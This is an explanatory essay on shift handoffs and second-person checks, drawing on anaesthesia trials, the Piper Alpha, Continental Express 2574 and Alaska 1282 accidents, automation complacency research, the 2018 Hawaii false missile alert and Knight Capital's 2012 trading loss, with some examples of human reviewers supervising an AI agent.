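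Meersch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care*, randomly assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German hospitals to either a complete change of anaesthetist during surgery or no change. Bad outcomes of the same three types occurred in 30% of the handoff group and 33% of the other group. The difference was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.8 percentage points in favour of handoffs to 1.9 points against. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the 6.8-point increase in risk from handoffs that the Ontario estimate would suggest for these patients.

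Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences that the Ontario records did not capture. Suppose a patient bleeds unexpectedly, and the operation runs so late that the anaesthetist's shift ends and a colleague takes over. The patient then does badly because of the bleeding. Jones and colleagues adjusted for the length of the operation, but not for what went wrong during it. After adjustment, patients with a handoff still had about twice the risk of bleeding and more than twice the risk of an unplanned return to the operating room. Difficult surgery seems at least as likely as a poor briefing to explain those complications.

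The handoffs may also have differed. According to notes on a talk by Meersch, published by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the trial left out night and weekend operations, when tired staff might brief each other badly. In the German hospitals, a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four operating rooms and may have known the patient throughout, whereas Canadian anaesthetists typically look after one patient directly. None of the hospitals used a standard handoff protocol. However, Meersch said her team had told staff what information to pass on, though not how. That may have made the trial's handoffs better than everyday ones.

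Later reviews do not settle the matter. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined the trial with 13 observational studies and estimated that handoffs were associated with a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications. But six of the eight studies behind that figure had adjusted ratios between 0.89 and 1.12, where 1 means no difference. Combining them with two higher results should not give a ratio near 1.44, so I would not rely on the 44% estimate. Adding more observational studies also does not remove a bias that most of them share, and Zou and colleagues say they cannot establish causation.

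I would give the trial more weight on daytime surgery, because random assignment handles confounders such as bleeding better than statistical adjustment can. The trial leaves open the effect of handovers at night, or when an exhausted anaesthetist has to choose between handing over and carrying on.

Fewer handoffs would also mean fewer chances for a newcomer to catch an existing error. In 1982, Cooper and colleagues published an analysis of anaesthetists' accounts of preventable incidents that involved a change of anaesthetist. The relieving anaesthetist had discovered an existing problem more often than the change had contributed to one. But the balance varied between hospitals, and in early results from one, changes of anaesthetist had caused as many incidents as they had uncovered.

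These accounts came from memory, so they cannot show how often handoffs lose information or reveal mistakes. They may also make handoffs look better than they are, because an anaesthetist who finds a colleague's mistake is likely to remember it, while one who never received a piece of information may not know it was missing. Still, they suggest one reason why the German trial found no overall harm. Some handoffs may lose information while others reveal a mistake, and these effects could roughly cancel out.

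### Do fixed formats suppress judgement?

Michael Cohen and Brian Hilligoss reviewed the research on hospital handoffs in 2010 and doubted that the case for standardisation was as strong as its supporters believed. In a 2012 article with another colleague, *A handoff is not a telegram*, they argued that the two people in a handoff work out an understanding of the patient together. The receiver contributes by asking questions, noticing what does not fit and drawing on her own experience. A hospital that treats the handoff as a message to transmit may improve the message but discourage this discussion.

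With a fixed format, the sender may concentrate on filling every heading and give a routine detail as much time as an alarming one. The receiver may wait for the next heading when she should interrupt. Long formats make these problems worse. Zou and colleagues describe an anaesthesia checklist with more than 24 items, and warn that a spoken handoff wastes time if it doesn't emphasise the critical information. Experienced staff may also reasonably object to working through headings that don't apply.

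Observations by Patterson and colleagues partly support this objection, since staff in four demanding settings handed over through questions and in no fixed order. But those staff usually had shared displays showing the state of the whole system. Patterson and colleagues point out that hospital staff lack such displays and have to convey more in words. A forgotten topic is therefore more dangerous on a ward than in a control room where the receiver can see the alarm.

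Supporters of I-PASS can also reply that it sets the headings but lets doctors decide what to say under them. It begins with the severity of the patient's illness, so the sender has to make a judgement before reciting anything, and it ends by inviting questions. In the nine hospitals, handoffs included more of the key information without taking noticeably longer.

This addresses the worry about judgement better than the worry about questions. A receiver can repeat the main points correctly without challenging any of them, and the researchers checked the recordings for read-back but not for questions such as "Do you know that for sure?" Testing whether a fixed order discourages such questions would require comparing teams using I-PASS with teams that received the same training and feedback but could cover the topics in any order.

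## How do steps outside procedure mislead the next supervisor?

Suppose an afternoon reviewer lets the company's AI agent write to the live customer database because the test copy has broken and a customer is waiting. The procedure requires her to log any change of access, but she doesn't bother because she plans to switch it back within ten minutes. Then a phone call distracts her and she forgets. The evening reviewer checks the log, which lists the agent as able to write only to the test copy, and approves a bulk deletion that would be harmless there but could erase live customer records.

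The next supervisor followed the procedure, but he relied on a log that was wrong because his colleague had changed the system without updating the log. A blank log might have prompted him to ask questions, but this one had an entry that was accurate until four o'clock and looked the same afterwards. The more he trusted the log, the less reason he had to check the agent's actual permissions.

### Slips and deliberate departures

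The afternoon reviewer chose not to write in the log, and she left the access open by accident. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, explained the difference in *Human Error* (1990). In a slip or a lapse, a person has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly or forgets part of it. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without wanting any harm.

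Reason and his colleagues later sorted violations by what leads to them. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* applies four of these types to 31 violations in community pharmacies. Fourteen were routine, meaning shortcuts staff took regularly, such as dispensing from unsigned prescriptions sent by a local doctors' practice. Eight were situational, meaning staff felt they had to depart from the procedure to get the job done, for example by skipping steps in an accuracy check because of a high workload. Four were optimising, meaning people tried to improve on a rule they may have found too restrictive, for example by supplying a controlled drug on a different date from the one on the prescription. The remaining five were exceptional, a type that *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* describes as unusual acts that colleagues do not share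 and leaders do not condone.

The pharmacy counts depend on what staff were willing to disclose, so they don't show how common each type is. But the type affects whether the next person is likely to find out what happened. People may not notice their own slips, and so can't mention them, whereas people who knowingly break a rule have to admit it to warn a colleague. Newcomers and contractors can't guess at routine shortcuts the way colleagues from the same crew often can. Situational violations tend to happen when people are busy and have the least time to explain what they did.

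*The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, separates obstacles that managers put there on purpose, such as a check of protective equipment, from obstacles nobody intended, such as a shortage of safety resources. Telling staff to follow the rules may help with the first kind but will not supply missing equipment.

### How departures become normal

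In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation of why shortcuts accumulate. In his model, people can vary how they work within three limits. The business fails if costs go too high, staff cannot sustain work that takes too much effort, and they may have an accident if they go past the limit of safe operation. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People quickly notice savings of money and effort, but they may not see the safety limit until they have crossed it.

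Rasmussen also pointed out that a person who skips one of a plant's several defences usually sees no effect, because the others still work. The danger of a shortcut therefore depends on which shortcuts other people are taking. For example, an operator may stop inspecting a valve because the log is reliable, while a mechanic stops filling in the log because operators inspect the valve. Either shortcut would be fairly safe on its own, but together they remove both checks on the valve.

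In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, examined how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had begun routinely flying in earlier. The fighter pilots did not expect friendly aircraft there. Snook called the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Groups can drift without trouble while they work apart, but when they suddenly depend on one another, each may assume that the others still follow the original rules.

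The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different kind of change in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers on the space shuttle programme repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the next flight's safe return seemed to support them. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this repeated acceptance of damage the normalisation of deviance. She argued that the engineers and managers had largely followed their organisation's rules, but that their idea of a normal result had shifted. People now often use her phrase to mean habitual rule-breaking.

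Rasmussen's model and the two case studies explain how drift can happen, but they don't measure how often it leads to harm. Snook and Vaughan both started from a disaster and worked backwards, so they would not have chosen to study an organisation that drifted for years without an accident.

### When is an adaptation safe?

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and others have replied that departures from procedure are an ordinary part of competent work. They contrast work as managers imagine it and write it down with work as people do it. Bainbridge noted that procedures leave gaps. People adjust to fill them, and the same habit of adjusting produces both good and bad results. Rasmussen had similarly observed that workers can disrupt an organisation by following every rule to the letter. If staff depart from procedures every day, finding a departure before an accident does not show that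 it caused the accident. Investigators would also have to look at days when nothing went wrong.

This is a good reason not to treat every departure from procedure as a fault. But it does little to justify leaving a particular departure alone because it has always worked, since the shuttle engineers had the same kind of evidence about their seals.

A better test is whether the next supervisor would now do something harmful if she followed the procedure and believed the record. She wouldn't if the reviewer had only read an agent's actions in a different order from the one on his checklist, so he needn't tell anyone. But if he changes what the agent can do, she might, so he has to correct the record or make sure she knows about the change.

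Telling people about a step outside procedure does not always make it safe. Staff on the Piper Alpha oil platform switched the firefighting pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the sea, to keep the intakes from sucking a diver in (Macleod and Richardson, 2018, *Piper Alpha*). Because diving was so regular, the pumps were on manual most of the time. When the platform caught fire in 1988, smoke and flames kept people from reaching the controls, and the platform's own system put no water on the fire. The practice was established, but it removed a defence against a much worse danger. Other platforms overrode their pumps only while divers were working close to the intakes. An adaptation is safer when the people making it know what the original rule protects against and limit the change to when they need it.

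### Piper Alpha, 1988

The fire on Piper Alpha began with one of its two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On 6 July 1988, pump B was running and pump A was out of service. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and Macleod and Richardson summarise its findings.

Separate permits covered the work on pump A. One was for maintenance on its motor coupling, which nobody had started. A crew working under another permit had removed the pump's pressure relief valve and had almost certainly closed the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange. According to *Process Safety*, a Society of Petroleum Engineers article, the valve job was still unfinished when the day shift ended at six o'clock.

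The platform's procedure required maintenance staff and operators to inspect the site and sign off permits together. But operators were busy with their own handoffs at that hour, so maintenance staff had begun signing alone and leaving the permit in the control room or the safety office. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits when they changed shift, and the operators' log often left out maintenance work.

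At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the night operators could not restart it. They would have known that pump A was waiting for maintenance that had not begun, so they could reasonably consider using it. The inquiry concluded that they did not know about the valve. The valve's suspended permit was in the safety office, where staff filed permits by trade, not location, so an operator looking for work on pump A could easily have missed it. The valve's position was on another floor, about 8 metres above the pump and 15 metres away. No lock prevented the operators from bringing the pump back into use.

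When they did so, condensate probably leaked past the plate. The inquiry thought that as little as 30 kilograms could have caused the first explosion, at about 22:00. The disaster killed 167 people.

Some of this is inference, because most of the wreckage sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived. According to The Herald, Michael Jones, counsel for the valve contractor, told the inquiry that the truth might never come out and that speculating was dangerous. His objection mainly concerns whether the contractor's men fitted the plate badly. The evidence about permits and handoffs is probably firmer, since surviving staff could describe how they normally worked. An accident that killed a rigger on the platform in September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the shift handoffs.

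### Continental Express Flight 2574, 1991

Three years later, on 11 September 1991, a small airliner broke up over Texas because 47 screws were missing from its tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) interviewed the maintenance staff and reconstructed the previous night. Its report, *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), includes a timeline of the shift change.

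The airline had scheduled new de-icing boots, which keep ice off the front edges of the tail. To replace a boot, mechanics had to remove the whole front edge on that side, held on by about 47 screws on top and another 47 underneath. The job belonged to the night shift, but an evening supervisor decided to start it early to help with their workload. He did not give his mechanics the work cards, which were in the night shift's package. Mechanics were supposed to note unfinished work on the backs of those cards, but without the cards, nobody did.

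Two mechanics began on the right side of the tail. An inspector volunteered to help, removed the top screws on the right, then walked across the tail and removed the top screws on the left. The bottom screws still held the left edge. The tail was about 20 feet above the ground, and nobody below could see that the top screws were missing.

Around ten o'clock, the night supervisor saw the inspector lying on the left side of the tail. He asked a second evening supervisor, who was in charge of a different aircraft, whether work had started there. That man looked up at the tail and said "No." The night supervisor then decided to replace only the right boot because of this answer, and said he would return the new left one to stock.

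Several other people passed on information without reaching anyone who could use it:

- The night inspector read the inspectors' handoff sheet at 22:05 and found nothing about this aircraft. The evening inspector made his entry at 22:30 and went home. The NTSB quotes the entry in two wordings, "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots" and "helped mechanic pull boots", neither of which mentions the screws or the left side.
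- One of the evening mechanics reported to the supervisor of the other aircraft, who sent him to tell a night mechanic instead. That mechanic later received a different assignment. He said he had told another mechanic, who did not recall it.
- The night mechanic who did get the job asked what the evening shift had done. He too asked the supervisor of the other aircraft, and heard only about some stripped screws on the right.

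The supervisor responsible for the aircraft left at about eleven without speaking to any other supervisor. If the evening mechanics did not know about the left-hand screws, even a full report from them would not have mentioned them, but the inspector certainly knew. He was supposed to be what the NTSB calls a "second set of eyes" on the mechanics' work, but once he had joined in, someone else needed to check his work too.

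Night staff moved the aircraft outside to make room and finished the right side in the dark. An inspector climbed onto the tail to help and did not notice the empty holes on the left. The work cards marked the job as requiring a special inspection, but the inspector who signed it off believed it did not need one and only walked around the tail. The next morning the aircraft flew to Laredo without incident. On the way back it flew faster, though still within its limit. The left edge tore off, and all 14 people on board died.

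The NTSB found that the airline's manual had adequate instructions for shift changes. It named the failure of staff at several levels to follow them as the probable cause, and management's failure to enforce the manual as a contributing factor. Board member John Lauber dissented. He wrote that the failures came from the "normal, accepted way of doing business" at the airline, so senior management had helped cause the accident. As evidence, he cited two earlier jobs on the same aircraft in which different employees had also departed from procedure.

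Two jobs are not much evidence about a whole airline, though Lauber understood that the investigators had stopped searching the records early. The number of people who made mistakes that night is better support for his view, since one careless employee could not have caused all of those failures. A regulator's inspection after the accident found "very few safety deficiencies", but paperwork would not have been a reliable way to find such failures. The NTSB points out that once someone has signed off a finished job, a later inspector cannot tell that the note for the next shift was missing.

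### Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, 2024

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit opening, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where the plug had been opened four months earlier and then closed without its four bolts.

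On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, agreed to replace them. On 6 September, a Spirit contractor recorded that he had done the work. Boeing quality staff exposed the false record the same day, when they inspected the aircraft and wrote that the rivets were "just painted over". The contractor later said he had confused the aircraft with another one.

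Boeing had to take out the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets. Whoever did this was supposed to create a removal record, listing each step needed to restore the plug and who had to sign for it. Staff discussed the job in a separate system for tracking requests. On 17 September, someone wrote there that any removal "needs to [be] written first", and an entry the next morning said that a mechanic was opening the "door". Nobody created the removal record. The tracking system contained a clue that the plug was open, but its entries did not count as production records.

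The one door specialist with experience of opening plugs was on leave for those two days. None of the staff the NTSB questioned said they knew who had opened the plug. A technician who needed to move a stand later found the plug lying open on it, and strapped the plug up so that it hung in the frame. Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, after the rivet repair, when none of the door team was on duty.

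The next day, a quality inspector gave final approval for the job that had uncovered the bad rivets. She told the NTSB that she had not looked at the aircraft and had only checked that staff had signed for every step listed for the rivet work, which they had. The bolts were not on the list because there was no removal record, and wall panels already covered the plug. Over the following flights, the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free.

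Because the NTSB could not establish who opened the plug, nobody can say which of Reason's categories applies. The person may have forgotten to create a removal record, not known that the job needed one, or skipped it to save time. The instructions on when to create one were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than requirements. Boeing had known about compliance problems for at least ten years.

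Boeing found 62 cases since 2018 in which staff had opened or removed a plug and created all the required records. These cases show that staff could follow the procedure, but not how often they failed to, because an opening that left no record would not appear in the search. Unlike in its 1992 finding, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, not the workers' failure to follow the rules.

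### The relay and the record

Piper Alpha was mainly a failure to pass on information. A permit for the valve existed, but the night operators did not see it and nobody told them about it. One sentence at the shift change, or a rule to keep suspended permits in the control room, arranged by equipment, might have prevented the explosion.

At Boeing, the failure was in the record. Probably no single conversation would have been enough, since many people worked on the aircraft and the quality inspector who gave the final approval was not taking over from whoever had removed the bolts. She needed a document that stayed with the aircraft. A better briefing between two shifts might have helped whoever closed the plug, but the NTSB could not find out what that person knew.

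On the Continental Express aircraft, both the written and the spoken handoffs failed. The cards were blank, so staff relied on word of mouth, and they took their questions and reports to a supervisor who was not in charge of the job. The NTSB judged that the accident would most likely not have happened if any one of several people had given a proper briefing. That is easier to see in hindsight, but completed cards would have let the night shift find out the state of the work without having to pick the right person to ask.

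In each case the next person also had trouble seeing the true state of the equipment. The valve was missing from a spot one floor above the pump, and the empty screw holes were on top of a tail in the dark. The bolts were briefly easier to check. On the evening someone closed the plug, Boeing employees exchanged a photograph of it shut, with no bolts in the three visible places. But they were discussing how to reinstall the cabin interior, and they had no removal record showing that anyone had taken bolts out.

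## What does automation add to the problem?

The valve, the screws and the bolts in those accidents stayed where people had left them. An automated system keeps running on a person's settings after she has gone home, so the colleague who takes over her task also has to find out what state the system is in.

### The state of the machine

An AI agent is merging duplicate customer records overnight. The outgoing reviewer tells her colleague, "It's merging the duplicates and should finish by morning." That describes the task well, but it isn't enough for her colleague to supervise the agent.

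The incoming reviewer needs to know the agent's mode, the setting that determines how it responds to a given input. In its normal mode, the agent asks before each merge, so an empty approval queue means it has nothing to do. If the outgoing reviewer has allowed it to merge records without asking, an empty queue could mean it is merging thousands of them.

Confusion about the autopilot's mode may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a much steeper descent. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, lists the crash in a presentation on automation.

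The reviewer also needs to tell her colleague about overrides and disabled alarms. If she muted a warning about failed merges because some test records kept setting it off, he will assume that no merges have failed. Some overrides matter only in an emergency, like the manual setting on Piper Alpha's firefighting pumps.

The incoming reviewer needs to know what the agent has already done in case he has to undo some of it. If the agent merged the first 500 records under a rule that the outgoing reviewer later corrected, he needs to know where the correction began. The agent's next actions can be more urgent. If it retries failed merges at two in the morning, it may do so during the nightly backup, and he can prevent this only if he hears about it before then.

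Operators can easily leave out what the automation is doing when they hand off, because people tend to report what has kept them busy. An operator who is holding a valve half open by hand can't go home until someone takes over. If an automatic controller is holding the valve, she can leave, and nothing will remind her to mention it. The setting may be on a screen, but her colleague has little reason to look for it unless he suspects she changed it.

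Even a supervisor who reports everything she knows may not know the machine's state, because people check reliable machines less.

### Automation complacency

Bainbridge (1983) wrote about this loss of attention, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they describe as the first empirical evidence of its effect on performance. Volunteers on a simple flight simulator kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the volunteers had to catch it while doing their other tasks.

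For some volunteers, the system detected a constant share of faults, either 88% or 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were much worse at catching the faults it missed. Overall, they caught about 33% of them, compared with 82% for the people whose system varied.

When the researchers took away the other tasks, volunteers detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the volunteers had been overloaded, not simply lazy or inattentive, and had taken attention away from the task that seemed to need it least.

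The experiment is limited by how unreliable its automation was. Even the better version missed one fault in eight, while a supervisor at work may go months without seeing a failure. That supervisor might check even less than the volunteers did, or might check more because a missed fault would have real consequences. Training doesn't seem to fully solve the problem. Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in 2010 and found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

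A change of shift creates the same competition for attention as the 1993 experiment did, although that experiment didn't include handoffs. The outgoing supervisor has notes to finish and questions to answer, so she may be checking the machine least carefully just before she describes it. If she says it has been fine all day, her colleague starts his shift sharing her confidence in the machine without having watched it himself.

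### Loss of situation awareness

Endsley defines situation awareness as noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A supervisor who has lost situation awareness may look at the display regularly and still not understand what the process is doing, whereas a complacent supervisor doesn't look often enough.

In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people recover when automation fails. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Depending on the level of automation, the system gave no help, recommended an option, acted if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or acted entirely on its own. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

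People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. The problem was worst under full automation, where participants noticed about as much as the others but understood less of it. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to participants passively watching decisions instead of actively working them out.

If the same thing happens at work, it makes handoffs harder in a way that better notes can't fix. The interns Chang and colleagues studied knew the background to their patients' care but failed to communicate it. A supervisor who has watched an automated system all day may not have that background, so she could read out the current values but not explain why the system set them.

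In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also covered a later stage. The stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by results, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A score of 1 means a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal.

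More automation usually went with better performance while the machine worked (an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments) and worse performance after it broke down (−0.34 across nine). More automation also went with lower situation awareness (−0.29 across 11), but less consistently. Awareness fell in five of those experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

These scores measure how consistently performance got worse, but not by how much. The method also counts any statistically insignificant difference as no difference, so it could miss real effects in small experiments.

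Onnasch and colleagues found a much sharper trade-off in six experiments that compared systems that only supplied or analysed information with systems that also helped choose the action. The averages were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers therefore recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group as the meta-analysis. The −0.90 average is therefore weak support for the recommendation, though the recommendation may well be right.

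It is also unclear how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. Only three of the 18 experiments tested people who were experts in the task. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in them. In 2020, they reported that tests with licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator did not show the expected trade-off. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies, for example, found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

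I think the experiments show that automation can leave people poorly prepared to take over, but not that it usually does so among professionals. They also provide little evidence about someone who has just arrived, because the person who had to recover from the failure had been watching from the start. An incoming supervisor has seen less of what led up to the failure but brings a fresh view.

### The false missile alert in Hawaii, 2018

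On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency had only meant to run a drill. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) describes the investigation that Oliveira, a retired general, carried out for the state.

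The agency's midnight shift had already run the drill once that night without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run it again at the eight o'clock shift change, without warning the officers, because a real attack would be hard to respond to then. The midnight supervisor told the day supervisor only minutes beforehand and gave no written notice, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee.

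The day supervisor knew there would be a drill but thought it was for the officers finishing their shift. The officers starting their shift therefore had no supervisor in the watch centre when the drill began. Oliveira also found that holding the drill during the shift change added to confusion about who was in charge.

The midnight supervisor telephoned the watch centre at about 8:05, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but contained the words "this is not a drill" in between.

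The two investigations differ on where those words came from. Wiley said the recording departed from the drill script and used language written for a real alert to broadcasters. The FCC's final report took the same view, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). Oliveira, however, wrote that the supervisor had recorded a script from the agency's checklist manual. He found that the manual's notification for a real attack included "This is not a drill", and he recommended removing those words from the practice version. If he was right, the supervisor may have thought the recording followed the procedure.

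The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". The other officers heard "exercise" and knew the threat was not real.

During the drill, staff only pretended to sound the sirens, but they used the real alert software. Its menu listed both a test missile alert and a live one. The officer selected the live alert and clicked "yes" when the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The same prompt appeared before a test, so it didn't show the officer which kind of alert was about to go out.

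It was hard to establish whether the officer believed the attack was real or simply chose the wrong item. The officer refused to speak to the FCC. In January, Wiley said investigators could not fully judge the officer's written statement, although it was accurate about the words "this is not a drill". Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. By April, the FCC had accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

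Whichever it was, one person could send the alert alone. McGinnis argued that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented it, since nobody else thought the attack was real. That seems likely, provided the second officer had heard the recording and not just the first officer's account of it.

Once the officer had clicked, most broadcasters' equipment and all four national mobile networks automatically relayed the message within seconds. McGinnis points out that the alert systems do not let broadcasters or phone companies question whether an alert is a mistake.

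Staff realised what had happened within about a minute, when their own phones sounded, and soon told the police and the counties. But the official correction did not reach the public's phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

At 8:12, the day supervisor told the officer to cancel the alert. According to the supervisor, the officer "just sat there", so a colleague took the mouse and did it. But the cancel command only stopped equipment from sending the alert again. It did not remove the warning from people's phones or tell anyone that it was false.

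The agency had no prepared message for a false alert. Managers wrongly believed they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency before sending a correction. When they reached it by phone, shortly after 8:30, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds on the type of message to use. Writing and sending the message took most of the next 15 minutes.

The agency had practised its missile checklist 26 times before that morning. According to Oliveira's copy of the checklist, the drill stopped after seven of the 20 steps and the steps for standing down came at the end, which may be why the practice had not solved the problem. The agency's planning staff had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, but nobody had added one.

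### Knight Capital, 2012

Hawaii's software did what the officer told it to do, but on 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of US share trading, traded shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order and paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

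The trouble began with Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, in 2003, but had left on its servers. Power Peg took a customer's order, sent smaller orders to the market to fill it, and stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted the shares and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, it would keep sending orders indefinitely if someone switched it on.

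In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The programmers reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete the Power Peg code so that the flag would start the new function. On any server that still had the old code, the flag would start Power Peg instead.

A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the installation was incomplete.

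At about 8:00 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about some early orders. It had sent 97 emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the order system and described the error as "Power Peg disabled".

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The information reached people who might have used it, but none of them had the job of acting on it. A reader who knew that Knight meant to get rid of Power Peg could also have taken "disabled" to mean that all was well. The SEC argued in its order that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the losses. That is plausible only if the person reading them had known enough to find the error alarming.

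When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders with the flag set and sent millions of orders to the market, which led to 4 million trades.

Senior staff at Knight soon saw large holdings building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly tell where the holdings came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but the screen staff were watching did not show it, so they had to already know it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no automatic warning, and could not stop the trading.

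Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, when previously the fault had affected only one server.

The SEC order does not explain why they did this, but undoing the latest change is a common response when software fails just after an update. It would have been sensible if the new code had been at fault and the old code safe. To see the danger, someone had to know that the eighth server had missed the update, that the flag's meaning had changed, and that Power Peg could no longer count. Programmers had made the change to Power Peg seven years earlier, and the order does not mention any handoff in which someone told the staff on duty about it.

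Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after a weekend test of its disaster recovery using made-up data. Users at one trading desk did not notice that their system was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. Knight made some changes to that desk's system and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. According to the SEC order, it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

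## What kinds of second-person check exist?

One officer was able to send Hawaii's false alert alone, and Knight Capital didn't require anyone to check the work of the technician who missed a server. A second person is the obvious remedy in both cases, but that person could do several quite different jobs.

Suppose a reviewer has to restore part of the company's customer database from a backup. Under a two-person rule, the restore won't start until she and a colleague have both authorised it with their own credentials. In peer checking, the colleague watches her work and speaks up if she is about to pick the wrong backup. In independent verification, she finishes the job, and he later checks the database himself for the right records. In approval by a second person, which banks call maker-checker or "four eyes", she prepares a request and he reads it before the restore starts.

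Separation of duties divides powers between people. For example, one employee can restore data, but only a colleague can delete backups or edit the log. The colleague may never review the restoration, but the employee who does it can't both damage the data and hide the evidence.

### The two-person rule in missile launches

Two officers staff each launch centre for the Minuteman, the US Air Force's land-based nuclear missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describe how a crew would have launched an older version. An alarm sounds, and a coded order comes over the loudspeaker. The officers check that the order is genuine by comparing its code with one in a sealed packet called an authenticator. They then unlock a small red safe and take one launch key each. The commander reads out the codes, the deputy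 repeats them, and both turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both. The launch also requires a vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) sets a delay of at least 30 minutes on a launch command from a single centre, so that other centres have time to notice and cancel it. That suggests a lone crew's command might eventually take effect if nobody stopped it. In *The myth of the big red button*, however, Wiese, an Air Force public affairs writer, quotes an officer in charge of launch codes as saying, "One crew can't launch by themselves".

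The rules let one officer sleep on duty, but both must stay awake at the most dangerous moments, when the authenticators are unlocked or no other centre can cancel a launch. At every change of crew, two people inspect the seals on the launch panels and other equipment, so the incoming officers have physical evidence that nobody has tampered with the panels and don't have to rely on the outgoing crew's word.

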